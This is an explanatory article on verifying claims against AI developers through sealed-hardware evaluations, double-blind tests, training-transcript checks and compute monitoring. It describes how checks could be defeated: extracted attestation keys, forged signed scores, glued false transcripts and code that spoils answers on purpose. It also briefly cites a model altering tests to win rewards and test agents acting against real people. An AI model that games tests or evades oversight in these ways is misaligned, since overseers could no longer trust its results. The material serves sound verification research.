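| The data included material the company said it had removed | A public filter flags less than a stated share of the committed data | Material that the filter misses |
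| The company used reinforcement learning and denied it | The committed procedure has no such phase | Training after the last commitment |
| The company rewarded the model for cheating | The run used a particular program to give rewards | Whether the rewarded answers were cheating |
| Managers knew and kept quiet | Nothing | Everything |

Proving a claim may expose a secret even when the claim can be written as an equation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually make the training procedure public, because the verifier needs to know which procedure the proof is about. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the procedure private and publish only a commitment to it. The regulator could then learn about the procedure only from the statements the developer proves.

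The claim about cheating is the hardest to classify. Suppose the developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to pass by altering the tests. The developer could commit to the reward program and prove that it used exactly that program, but the program might look harmless because the cheating would be in the model's answers. No one can write an equation that recognises every form of cheating, so the regulator would have to read a sample of the rewarded answers, and the developer would have to disclose some of its training records.

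## Tests inside sealed hardware: Attestable Audits

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can keep both the developer's model weights and the regulator's test questions secret, and it slows the test only slightly. If the developer instead proves the score with cryptography, it has to see the questions, and the proof takes far more computation than the test itself. Using an enclave, however, requires both sides to trust the chip's maker and anyone with access to the machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI models in enclaves and describes a small prototype. Despite the similar name, the design does not use the zero-knowledge proofs that the company Attestable develops.

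### How the test works

In the previous section's example, an employee says the March checkpoint scored 71%, while the developer's risk report gives 48% and its threshold for extra security is 60%. The regulator could test the checkpoint in an enclave as follows:

1. Both sides inspect and agree on the program that will control the enclave. Its code is public, so each side can calculate what its hash should be.
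2. The machine starts the enclave, and the hardware hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The program creates two linked keys inside the enclave. The private one never leaves.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the software's hash and the new public key.
5. Each side checks the statement, then uses the public key to encrypt its secrets. The developer sends in the weights, and the regulator sends in the questions and the scoring code.
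6. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and gives out a single result, such as 71%.
7. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. The enclave then shuts down and loses everything in its memory.

The hash in step 2 builds up layer by layer:

new hash = hash(old hash, hash of the next layer)

The final hash changes if any layer does, from the firmware that starts the machine to the program itself, and software that loads later can't restore the original hash.

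The chip signs the statement in step 4 using a secret that its maker built into it. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so a regulator in another country can tell that a genuine chip signed it. The statement has to include the enclave's new public key. Otherwise someone could pass on a genuine statement with their own key and read whatever the regulator encrypted with that key. The regulator also sends a random number for the chip to include in the statement, which stops the developer from reusing an old one.

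| | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Has them | Sees only a hash |
| Questions and scoring code | Sees only a hash | Has them |
| The model's answers | Can't see them | Can't see them |
| Score | Sees it | Sees it |

The regulator's scoring code runs in the same enclave as the model's weights, so a dishonest regulator could try to use it to extract some of them. The enclave therefore runs the code in a sandbox, and a single score is too short to reveal much of the weights.

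An enclave can also run the model after the test and sign each answer together with the model's hash and score. Users could then check that the model answering them is the one that passed. Signed answers would have made it obvious that the version of Llama 4 on LMArena was not the one people could download. But signed answers would not show what else a company runs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the same machine could start a second enclave with a different model.

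### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran on four processor cores without a GPU. To fit the model, Llama-3.1-8B, into memory, they rounded its weights to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), toxic answers and summaries of news articles.

| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
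|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens per second, writing 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, would take about three hours. The enclave itself slowed the model by only 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the extra cost. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but their own measurements show that this ratio is for a processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48.

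### Confidential GPUs

Newer GPUs can join the enclave. The hardware encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU signs its own statement. *EnclaveX* describes how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, where the processor's enclave sends the GPU a random number and the GPU signs a report containing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and almost none for one with 70 billion.

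A frontier model is too large for a single GPU. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated enclaves on AI chips as needing more research before regulators could rely on them, mainly because they did not work across several GPUs. By June that limit was gone. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight linked GPUs, with and without the protection. The protection slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. When the software was badly configured, the slowdown was 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%, because the GPUs have to encrypt so much of the data they send each other.

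Each of those GPUs has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight could hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight, with some room to spare. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds, and they used only one machine, while the largest models need several.

Proofs still take much more computation. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token, on one processor core, to prove the output of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Schnabl's prototype took about half a second on four cores for a model of the same size, or roughly a seventieth of the processor time. Proofs run far faster on GPUs, but zkLLM still took hundreds of times as long as the calculation it was proving.

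### Google's pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in an enclave. Evaluators who test a closed model through its normal interface have to send their questions to the developer. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare this problem to an exam in which a perfect score means little if the student has seen the questions.

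*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, which used one NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, supplied questions on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve kept by the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a public body, ran a separate test of harmful content specific to Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or answers and the evaluators could not see the weights.

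The pilot differed from Attestable Audits in two ways. AVERI's staff received and judged the model's answers, so more than a score left the sealed hardware. Each side also had to approve the other's code before it ran. If a developer wants to hide part of its code, the software can check that the hidden part uses only a fixed list of harmless operations, none of which sends data out.

Google could not get its model to run this way in time, so outsiders could not inspect all of its code. AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also could not rebuild some of the system software to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. This arrangement still protects the questions better than a promise not to keep them. It would be much less convincing in an investigation of Google, because the evaluators would depend on the accused company for both the machine and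 the evidence about it. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that organisations can agree to such a test, but readers cannot tell what they learned from it.

Agreeing on the terms of a test seems to take longer than running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute session. With real secrets, lawyers and security staff also have to review everything. A regulator should therefore settle the contract and the control program with each developer before any tip arrives, because a sudden request to negotiate would alert the developer. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software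 in its own evaluations and to draw on the results for voluntary standards, which could shorten these negotiations.

### Trusting a chip

A regulator can trust a zero-knowledge proof no matter who owns the computer that produced it, because the proof relies on mathematics, but an enclave's statement is only as trustworthy as the key used to sign it. The chip's maker can certify keys, so it could certify one for a chip that doesn't exist. Gloria Z finds this the hardest part of the hardware to accept, since anyone with a certified key can sign a false statement about any program.

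Physical access is a more immediate problem. Cloud customers mostly want protection from the provider's software and staff, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that hardware makers have given up resistance to physical attacks to keep enclaves fast. In 2025, researchers with physical access to current hardware extracted its attestation keys. A developer that did the same to its own machine could, without running the test, sign a statement that the March checkpoint scored 48%. It could also pose as the enclave and decrypt the regulator's questions. Locked cages and cameras deter a dishonest technician in someone else's data centre, but a developer that owns the building controls them and can practise the attack on as many chips as it likes.

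The software can have flaws even if the chip is secure. Meta uses enclaves to process WhatsApp messages with AI, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems with that system. Eight were serious and could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Gloria Z, who draws on the audit, thinks the most likely weakness is anything the hash leaves out, such as a settings file. If the hash doesn't cover a setting that turns on logging, the developer can turn logging on and the signature will still be valid.

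The most direct remedy for physical attacks is to put the machine on neutral premises, and the 2024 trial's design already allowed a third party to host it. The regulator could choose the chips, record their identities and accept statements only from them, so keys from any other chip would be useless. Neutral premises also protect the developer, because a regulator that hosted the machine itself could use the same attacks to steal the weights.

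Tamper-evident seals can show whether anyone has opened the machine between tests. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes such seals but never relies on them alone. Its design does not need a chip that both sides trust. Fast, complicated chips do the heavy computing on isolated machines. Much simpler devices, which are easier for both sides to take apart and check, calculate hashes, compare results and control what information leaves.

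Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of breaking each of two makers' chips, independently. Its chance of forging matching results from both is only 1%, but its chance of seeing the questions, which requires breaking just one, rises from 10% to 19%. This may be worthwhile for a disputed score, especially if the regulator can write new questions.

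These measures might not stop a government. Ansari rates no method of overseeing models in use as adequate against an operator with the resources of a powerful state, and lists subverted attestation among the threats.

### Testing the leaked claim

Unlike a proof, hiding the questions from the developer stops it from training later checkpoints to fail them, so the regulator can reuse them and compare the results. It also keeps questions about real weaknesses in networks from spreading.

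The largest advantage is protection for the source. Suppose the employee also sent the 200 questions from the March test. The regulator could run exactly those questions and check whether the score is near 71%, without showing the developer that it has them. The developer could still find out in two ways. It could hash its own copy of the questions and look for a match in the signed statement, so the regulator should add a secret random number to the test file. It might also recognize a score of exactly 71%, so the score should go only to the regulator, which OpenMined's software allows.

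As with a proof, the regulator needs an earlier commitment to confirm that the tested file is the March checkpoint. But the enclave can calculate an ordinary file hash, so the regulator could also compare that hash directly with one from the employee.

A valid signature does not show that the test was any good. On MMLU, the Llama model in the enclave got 51.4% right. The unrounded model got 58.9% on a GPU, and Llama's developers reported 66.7% after showing the model five worked examples before each question. Some of the loss in the enclave came from answers the scoring code could not read. Without those, the score was 57.4%. A similar 15-point drop would take the model in the leak from 71% to 56%, below the developer's 60% threshold. The developer could then publish a validly signed statement that seems to refute a true claim.

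The developer could also cause such a drop on purpose. If it supplies secret code for running the model, that code could recognise questions about break-ins and spoil the answers. Restricting the code to a list of harmless operations stops it from sending the questions out, but it could still make the answers worse with ordinary arithmetic. The regulator should insist on public code for everything except the weights, or at least on the same code that the developer's own staff use with the model.

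A sealed test can miss abilities that depend on tools. The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave agents internet access in a test of hacking ability because an attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that some of the agents acted against real people and that AISI has since tightened its controls. An enclave with no outside connection avoids that danger, but the regulator would have to build a realistic network inside it for the agents to attack.

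Before testing the checkpoint, the regulator can try its program on a public model with a known score. If the program gives a much lower score, it needs better prompts, more attempts per question or less strict scoring. Seeing the model's answers would also help, since they show whether the model answered incorrectly, refused or wrote "the answer is B" where the program expected "B".

If the checkpoint still scores 56%, the regulator needs to know how the developer's team got 71%. The transcripts of the March test would show this, but the developer may not want outsiders to read them. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open model inside an enclave to repeatedly check a developer's internal practices. The model could read the transcripts and report only the prompts, the number of attempts and the score. This would avoid the conflict of interest that METR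 faced when it used OpenAI's own model to read OpenAI's transcripts, but the regulator would still need to check a sample of the open model's work.

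## Checking a training run against compute records

If an employee says that a developer secretly trained a large model, the developer can deny that the model exists, which leaves the regulator with no weights to test in sealed hardware. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and several months, so it leaves records in several places. The regulator can use those records to expose a false denial, but confirming a true one is much harder.

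### What the run would have needed

In this example, the employee says the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold in California's SB 53. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at most. During training it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is more realistic. With 100,000 chips, the run would take:

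3 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days

With 10,000 chips, the run would take nearly two and a half years. Renting 100,000 chips for 87 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $417 million, and buying them at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, the 100,000-chip run would need 100 megawatts.

| Record | Who has it | What an outsider can see |
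|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs (which job ran on which chips, and when) | The developer or its cloud company | Nothing |
| Chip purchases | The developer, the seller and their banks | At most, yearly spending totals |
| Cloud bills | The developer and the cloud company | Nothing |
| Electricity use | The data centre's owner and the power company | The building, its power lines and its heat |
| Traffic between chips | Usually nobody, because there is too much to store | Nothing |
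| Checkpoints, training data and code | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer releases them |

The seller, the cloud company and the power company have their own copies of some records, and the developer can't alter those copies. A regulator with the right powers could request them first, without alerting the developer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Even telling them apart would not be enough to check a claim about a large developer, because it openly trains some models and runs others for customers (known as inference). The verifier has to find out whether the work the developer admits to accounts for everything its chips did.

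### Does the declared work add up?

Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. Suppose the developer has 500,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they could do 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 87 days. The secret run would use a fifth of these. The developer declares only the other 1.2 × 10²⁷ and says its chips averaged 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is 32% of their top speed rather than the actual 40%.

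That excuse is hard to disprove. Depending on the work, the hardware and the software, a chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its top speed. The developer could also pad its declaration by listing the same job twice or including calculations its chips never did. The verifier would have to estimate how fast each declared job could have run, and an error of a few percentage points could hide the whole secret run.

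A smaller developer would find the secret run harder to hide. If the developer had 150,000 chips, the run would take up two thirds of their capacity, and the developer would have to claim that the chips had averaged 13% of their top speed.

### Snapshots of the weights

Records made inside the chips could show what they were working on. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that works as follows:

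1. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies those weights to the developer's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy and saves the hash on the chip, where no other software can write.
3. Inspectors later choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
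4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier tests whether the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights.

The random timing prevents the developer from swapping in harmless weights just before a snapshot, and the hash prevents it from doing so afterwards.

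One intact chip from the secret run could be enough to expose it. A simplified version of Shavit's formula gives the number of chips *n* that inspectors must check to find one with probability *p*:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*ft*)))

Here *q* is the share of the developer's chips that took part, *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and *t* is the length of the run in days. In the example *q* is 20%, and Shavit suggests about one snapshot every ten days. After 87 days, a chip would almost certainly have at least one, so checking 14 of the 500,000 chips gives a 95% chance of finding one that took part. If inspectors draw chips at random all year, the developer also can't tell whether a tip prompted a particular visit.

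Finding smaller runs among more chips takes far more work. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips, would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

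A developer with an incriminating hash could still submit a false transcript. For example, it could describe one long run as four short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none seems to exceed 10²⁶ operations. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a public program generates from a short number. The verifier can then rerun the program to check the weights. Catching other false transcripts requires tests of the training itself.

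### Testing a training transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined existing tests of this kind with new ones. The most reliable, which they took from earlier research, is to re-run a segment. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript. They never match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier calculates an error:

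error = distance between the two results / average distance they moved from the starting checkpoint

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, both 0 at the start of a segment, and the developer reports that they ended at 3 and 4, a distance of 5 from where they started. If the re-run gives 3 and 3.9, the two results are 0.1 apart, an error of 2%, which might be hardware noise. If it gives 4 and 3, they are 1.41 apart and the error is 28%, so the developer probably used different data or settings from those it reported. The verifier can set the limit for acceptable error by repeating honest training and measuring how much the results vary.

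Re-running every segment would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper test. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

In a genuine transcript, memorisation of a piece of text jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, a jump that is missing from a made-up checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the computing power the original training used. For the run in the leak, the test would still occupy 1,300 chips for 87 days.

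Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They then tried four kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | How they made it | How they detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Glued runs | Switched to a different training run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data |
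| Invented checkpoints | Averaged two real checkpoints in different proportions | The loss looked normal, but the jumps in memorisation were missing |
| Undeclared extra data | Added 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | The memorisation test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far and a re-run confirmed it |
| Skipped data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Too many of the declared texts showed little memorisation |

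The glued transcript is the kind of false transcript most relevant to the leak. A developer could join the start of a much smaller run to the last part of its secret run and declare 10²⁶ operations instead of the 3 × 10²⁶ it actually used.

A developer might also look for a different, innocent dataset that leads to the same final weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character reshuffles the whole dataset, so the developer can't gradually adjust the data until it leads to those weights.

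The method needs all the data, or at least each large batch of it, to exist before training on it begins. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own data as it trains, so this protection doesn't work there, which is a serious gap because frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The tests can also miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and a developer could skip some declared data to cancel out the unusual weight movement that extra data causes. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, but the largest that Choi and colleagues examined had only a billion weights.

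### How many segments to re-run

If 1% of the segments in a transcript are false, 300 random checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The verifier needs about 300 checks whether the transcript has 10,000 segments or a million, so it is cheaper to divide the run into more and shorter segments. For the run in the leak:

| Segments | Length of each on 100,000 chips | Share to re-run | Time to re-run 300 on 1,000 chips |
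|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 hours | 30% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 12.5 minutes | 3% | 260 days |
| 100,000 | 75 seconds | 0.3% | 26 days |

Shorter segments require more storage. At ten terabytes per checkpoint, 100,000 checkpoints would fill a million terabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest instead that the developer re-run a segment the verifier has chosen and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks one of those shorter segments, and the developer and verifier repeat the process until the segment is small enough for the verifier to re-run.

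If only one of 10,000 segments is false, re-running 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. The verifier should therefore start with the tests that need little compute and run them on every segment, then re-run any segments that look suspicious, along with a random sample.

### How ready the technology is

Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. The other three are technical:

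| Layer | How it could check the leaked claim | Readiness in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log or sign a record of their work, as in Shavit's design | Some versions are already common, but attackers could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data that chips exchange | Developers could add some to existing machines, but the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
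| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Developers could add them to existing machines, but the sensors and methods need more work |

Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but they give no dates. Security flaws in a chip often can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A network tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample of the data.

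A year later, Scher (2026) similarly concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that monitoring what chips do still needs significant research. The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research, and two of the simpler ones would suit the leaked claim. The first would require developers to keep records of their computing jobs, code changes and meetings, and to hand over whichever ones inspectors select. The second would require them to submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no prohibited work is under way. Scher doubts that such statements would stop a highly competent cheat. Still, a developer hiding a prohibited run would need several named employees to lie, and any of them might report the run instead.

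### Prototypes from 2026

The clearest progress has been with sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training and inference alternated on the chip, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds.

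It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 500,000 chips would produce about 57,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to look for alarms that persist on many chips at once. The model in the experiment had only 168 million weights and ran on a single chip.

A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method needs only two readings per second and, at a 1% false-alarm rate, detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide.

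Only drastically varying the amount of work in each step helped hide a run, and a day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs that did this. In small training experiments, this trick required 93–267% more computing power to reach the same result. If this held at full scale, the 87-day run would take between 168 and 319 days. However, Kimpson and colleagues simulated all their power data and have not tested the method on a real data centre.

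Either sensor could expose secret training in a data centre that the developer says it uses only for inference. If the developer openly trains models there, the sensors would detect training but could not identify the model, so the verifier would still need a transcript.

Tools for keeping such records exist on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working system that runs training jobs submitted by engineers and produces a signed record with hashes of the data and the finished model. So far it handles small models for tables and images, and a developer could train its secret model elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the traffic of a whole cluster for later checks. The device is still a design, and it doesn't address chips the developer never declared.

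### Proving that there was no other run

Even if a developer gives a verifier perfect transcripts of every run it admits to, the employee can still say there was another one. To refute that claim, the verifier has to know about all the chips the developer could have used, including rented chips and those of its partners.

A verifier can reject a claim without accounting for every chip. If the employee says the run took place within a certain six months, it would have needed at least 48,000 chips running throughout. A verifier who has accounted for all but 10,000 of the chips the developer could have used can therefore reject the claim, provided the records for the known chips have no large gaps. With chips five times as fast, fewer than 10,000 would be enough for the run, so the count has to become more exact as chips improve.

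Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners that would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips. The directory would record each sale, and random inspections would confirm that owners still had their chips. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, and governments might not be able to find all of them. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verification. A company would find it harder than a government to hide one, because a regulator could demand records from its suppliers, banks and landlords.

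Timing is as much of a problem as completeness. If the developer installs Shavit's firmware in June, after the leak, the chips will have no snapshots from a run that ended in May. A newly installed sensor like Kimpson's could also fail. If the secret run were still going when a verifier made the sensor's reference recording, the detector could classify training as normal. In Kimpson's experiment, adding just 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no extra alarms that might have revealed the fault.

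The verifier has to rely on existing records for the period before the leak. The best evidence is records held by other companies, or records that match a hash the developer deposited with a third party at the time. Scheduler logs kept only by the developer are much weaker evidence, because the developer could have deleted the secret job from them before handing them over.

The employee can make the claim easier to check by naming the data centre and the dates. The verifier then needs a complete account of one site for three months, which the cloud company or the building's owner may be able to provide. But these details also narrow down who the employee could be, perhaps to the few people who could see the schedule for that site. Demanding a year of records for all the developer's sites would be safer for the employee.

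### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Monitoring could slow training down. Chips that train a model together often have to wait for the slowest one, so a snapshot on one chip can hold up all the others. With 100,000 chips and one snapshot per chip every ten days, there would be 10,000 snapshots a day. If each stopped the whole run for one second, the run would lose almost 12% of its time. The verifier could instead accept one snapshot per chip every 100 days, which would reduce the loss to about 1% but require inspectors to check 25 chips instead of 14. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% loss much more readily than a 20% loss.

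Training transcripts also contain nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret, but Choi and colleagues assumed in their tests that the verifier can see the data, weights and code. Shavit proposes using a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the files, then loads the files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, runs the tests and reports whether the transcript passed. The cluster would need hardware similar enough to the developer's to reproduce its training. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that requirement, but they still take too much computation for a whole frontier run.

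The surveillance objection is more serious, because a system that records what chips do could also let a government watch what people do with them. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research. The risk is greatest with inference, because checking it by re-running samples requires storing customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

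Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, would also limit monitoring to large collections of specialised chips and exempt personal computers. This would miss some important work. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. But the exemption would not help a developer hide the run described in the leak, which would take eight H100s almost 3,000 years.
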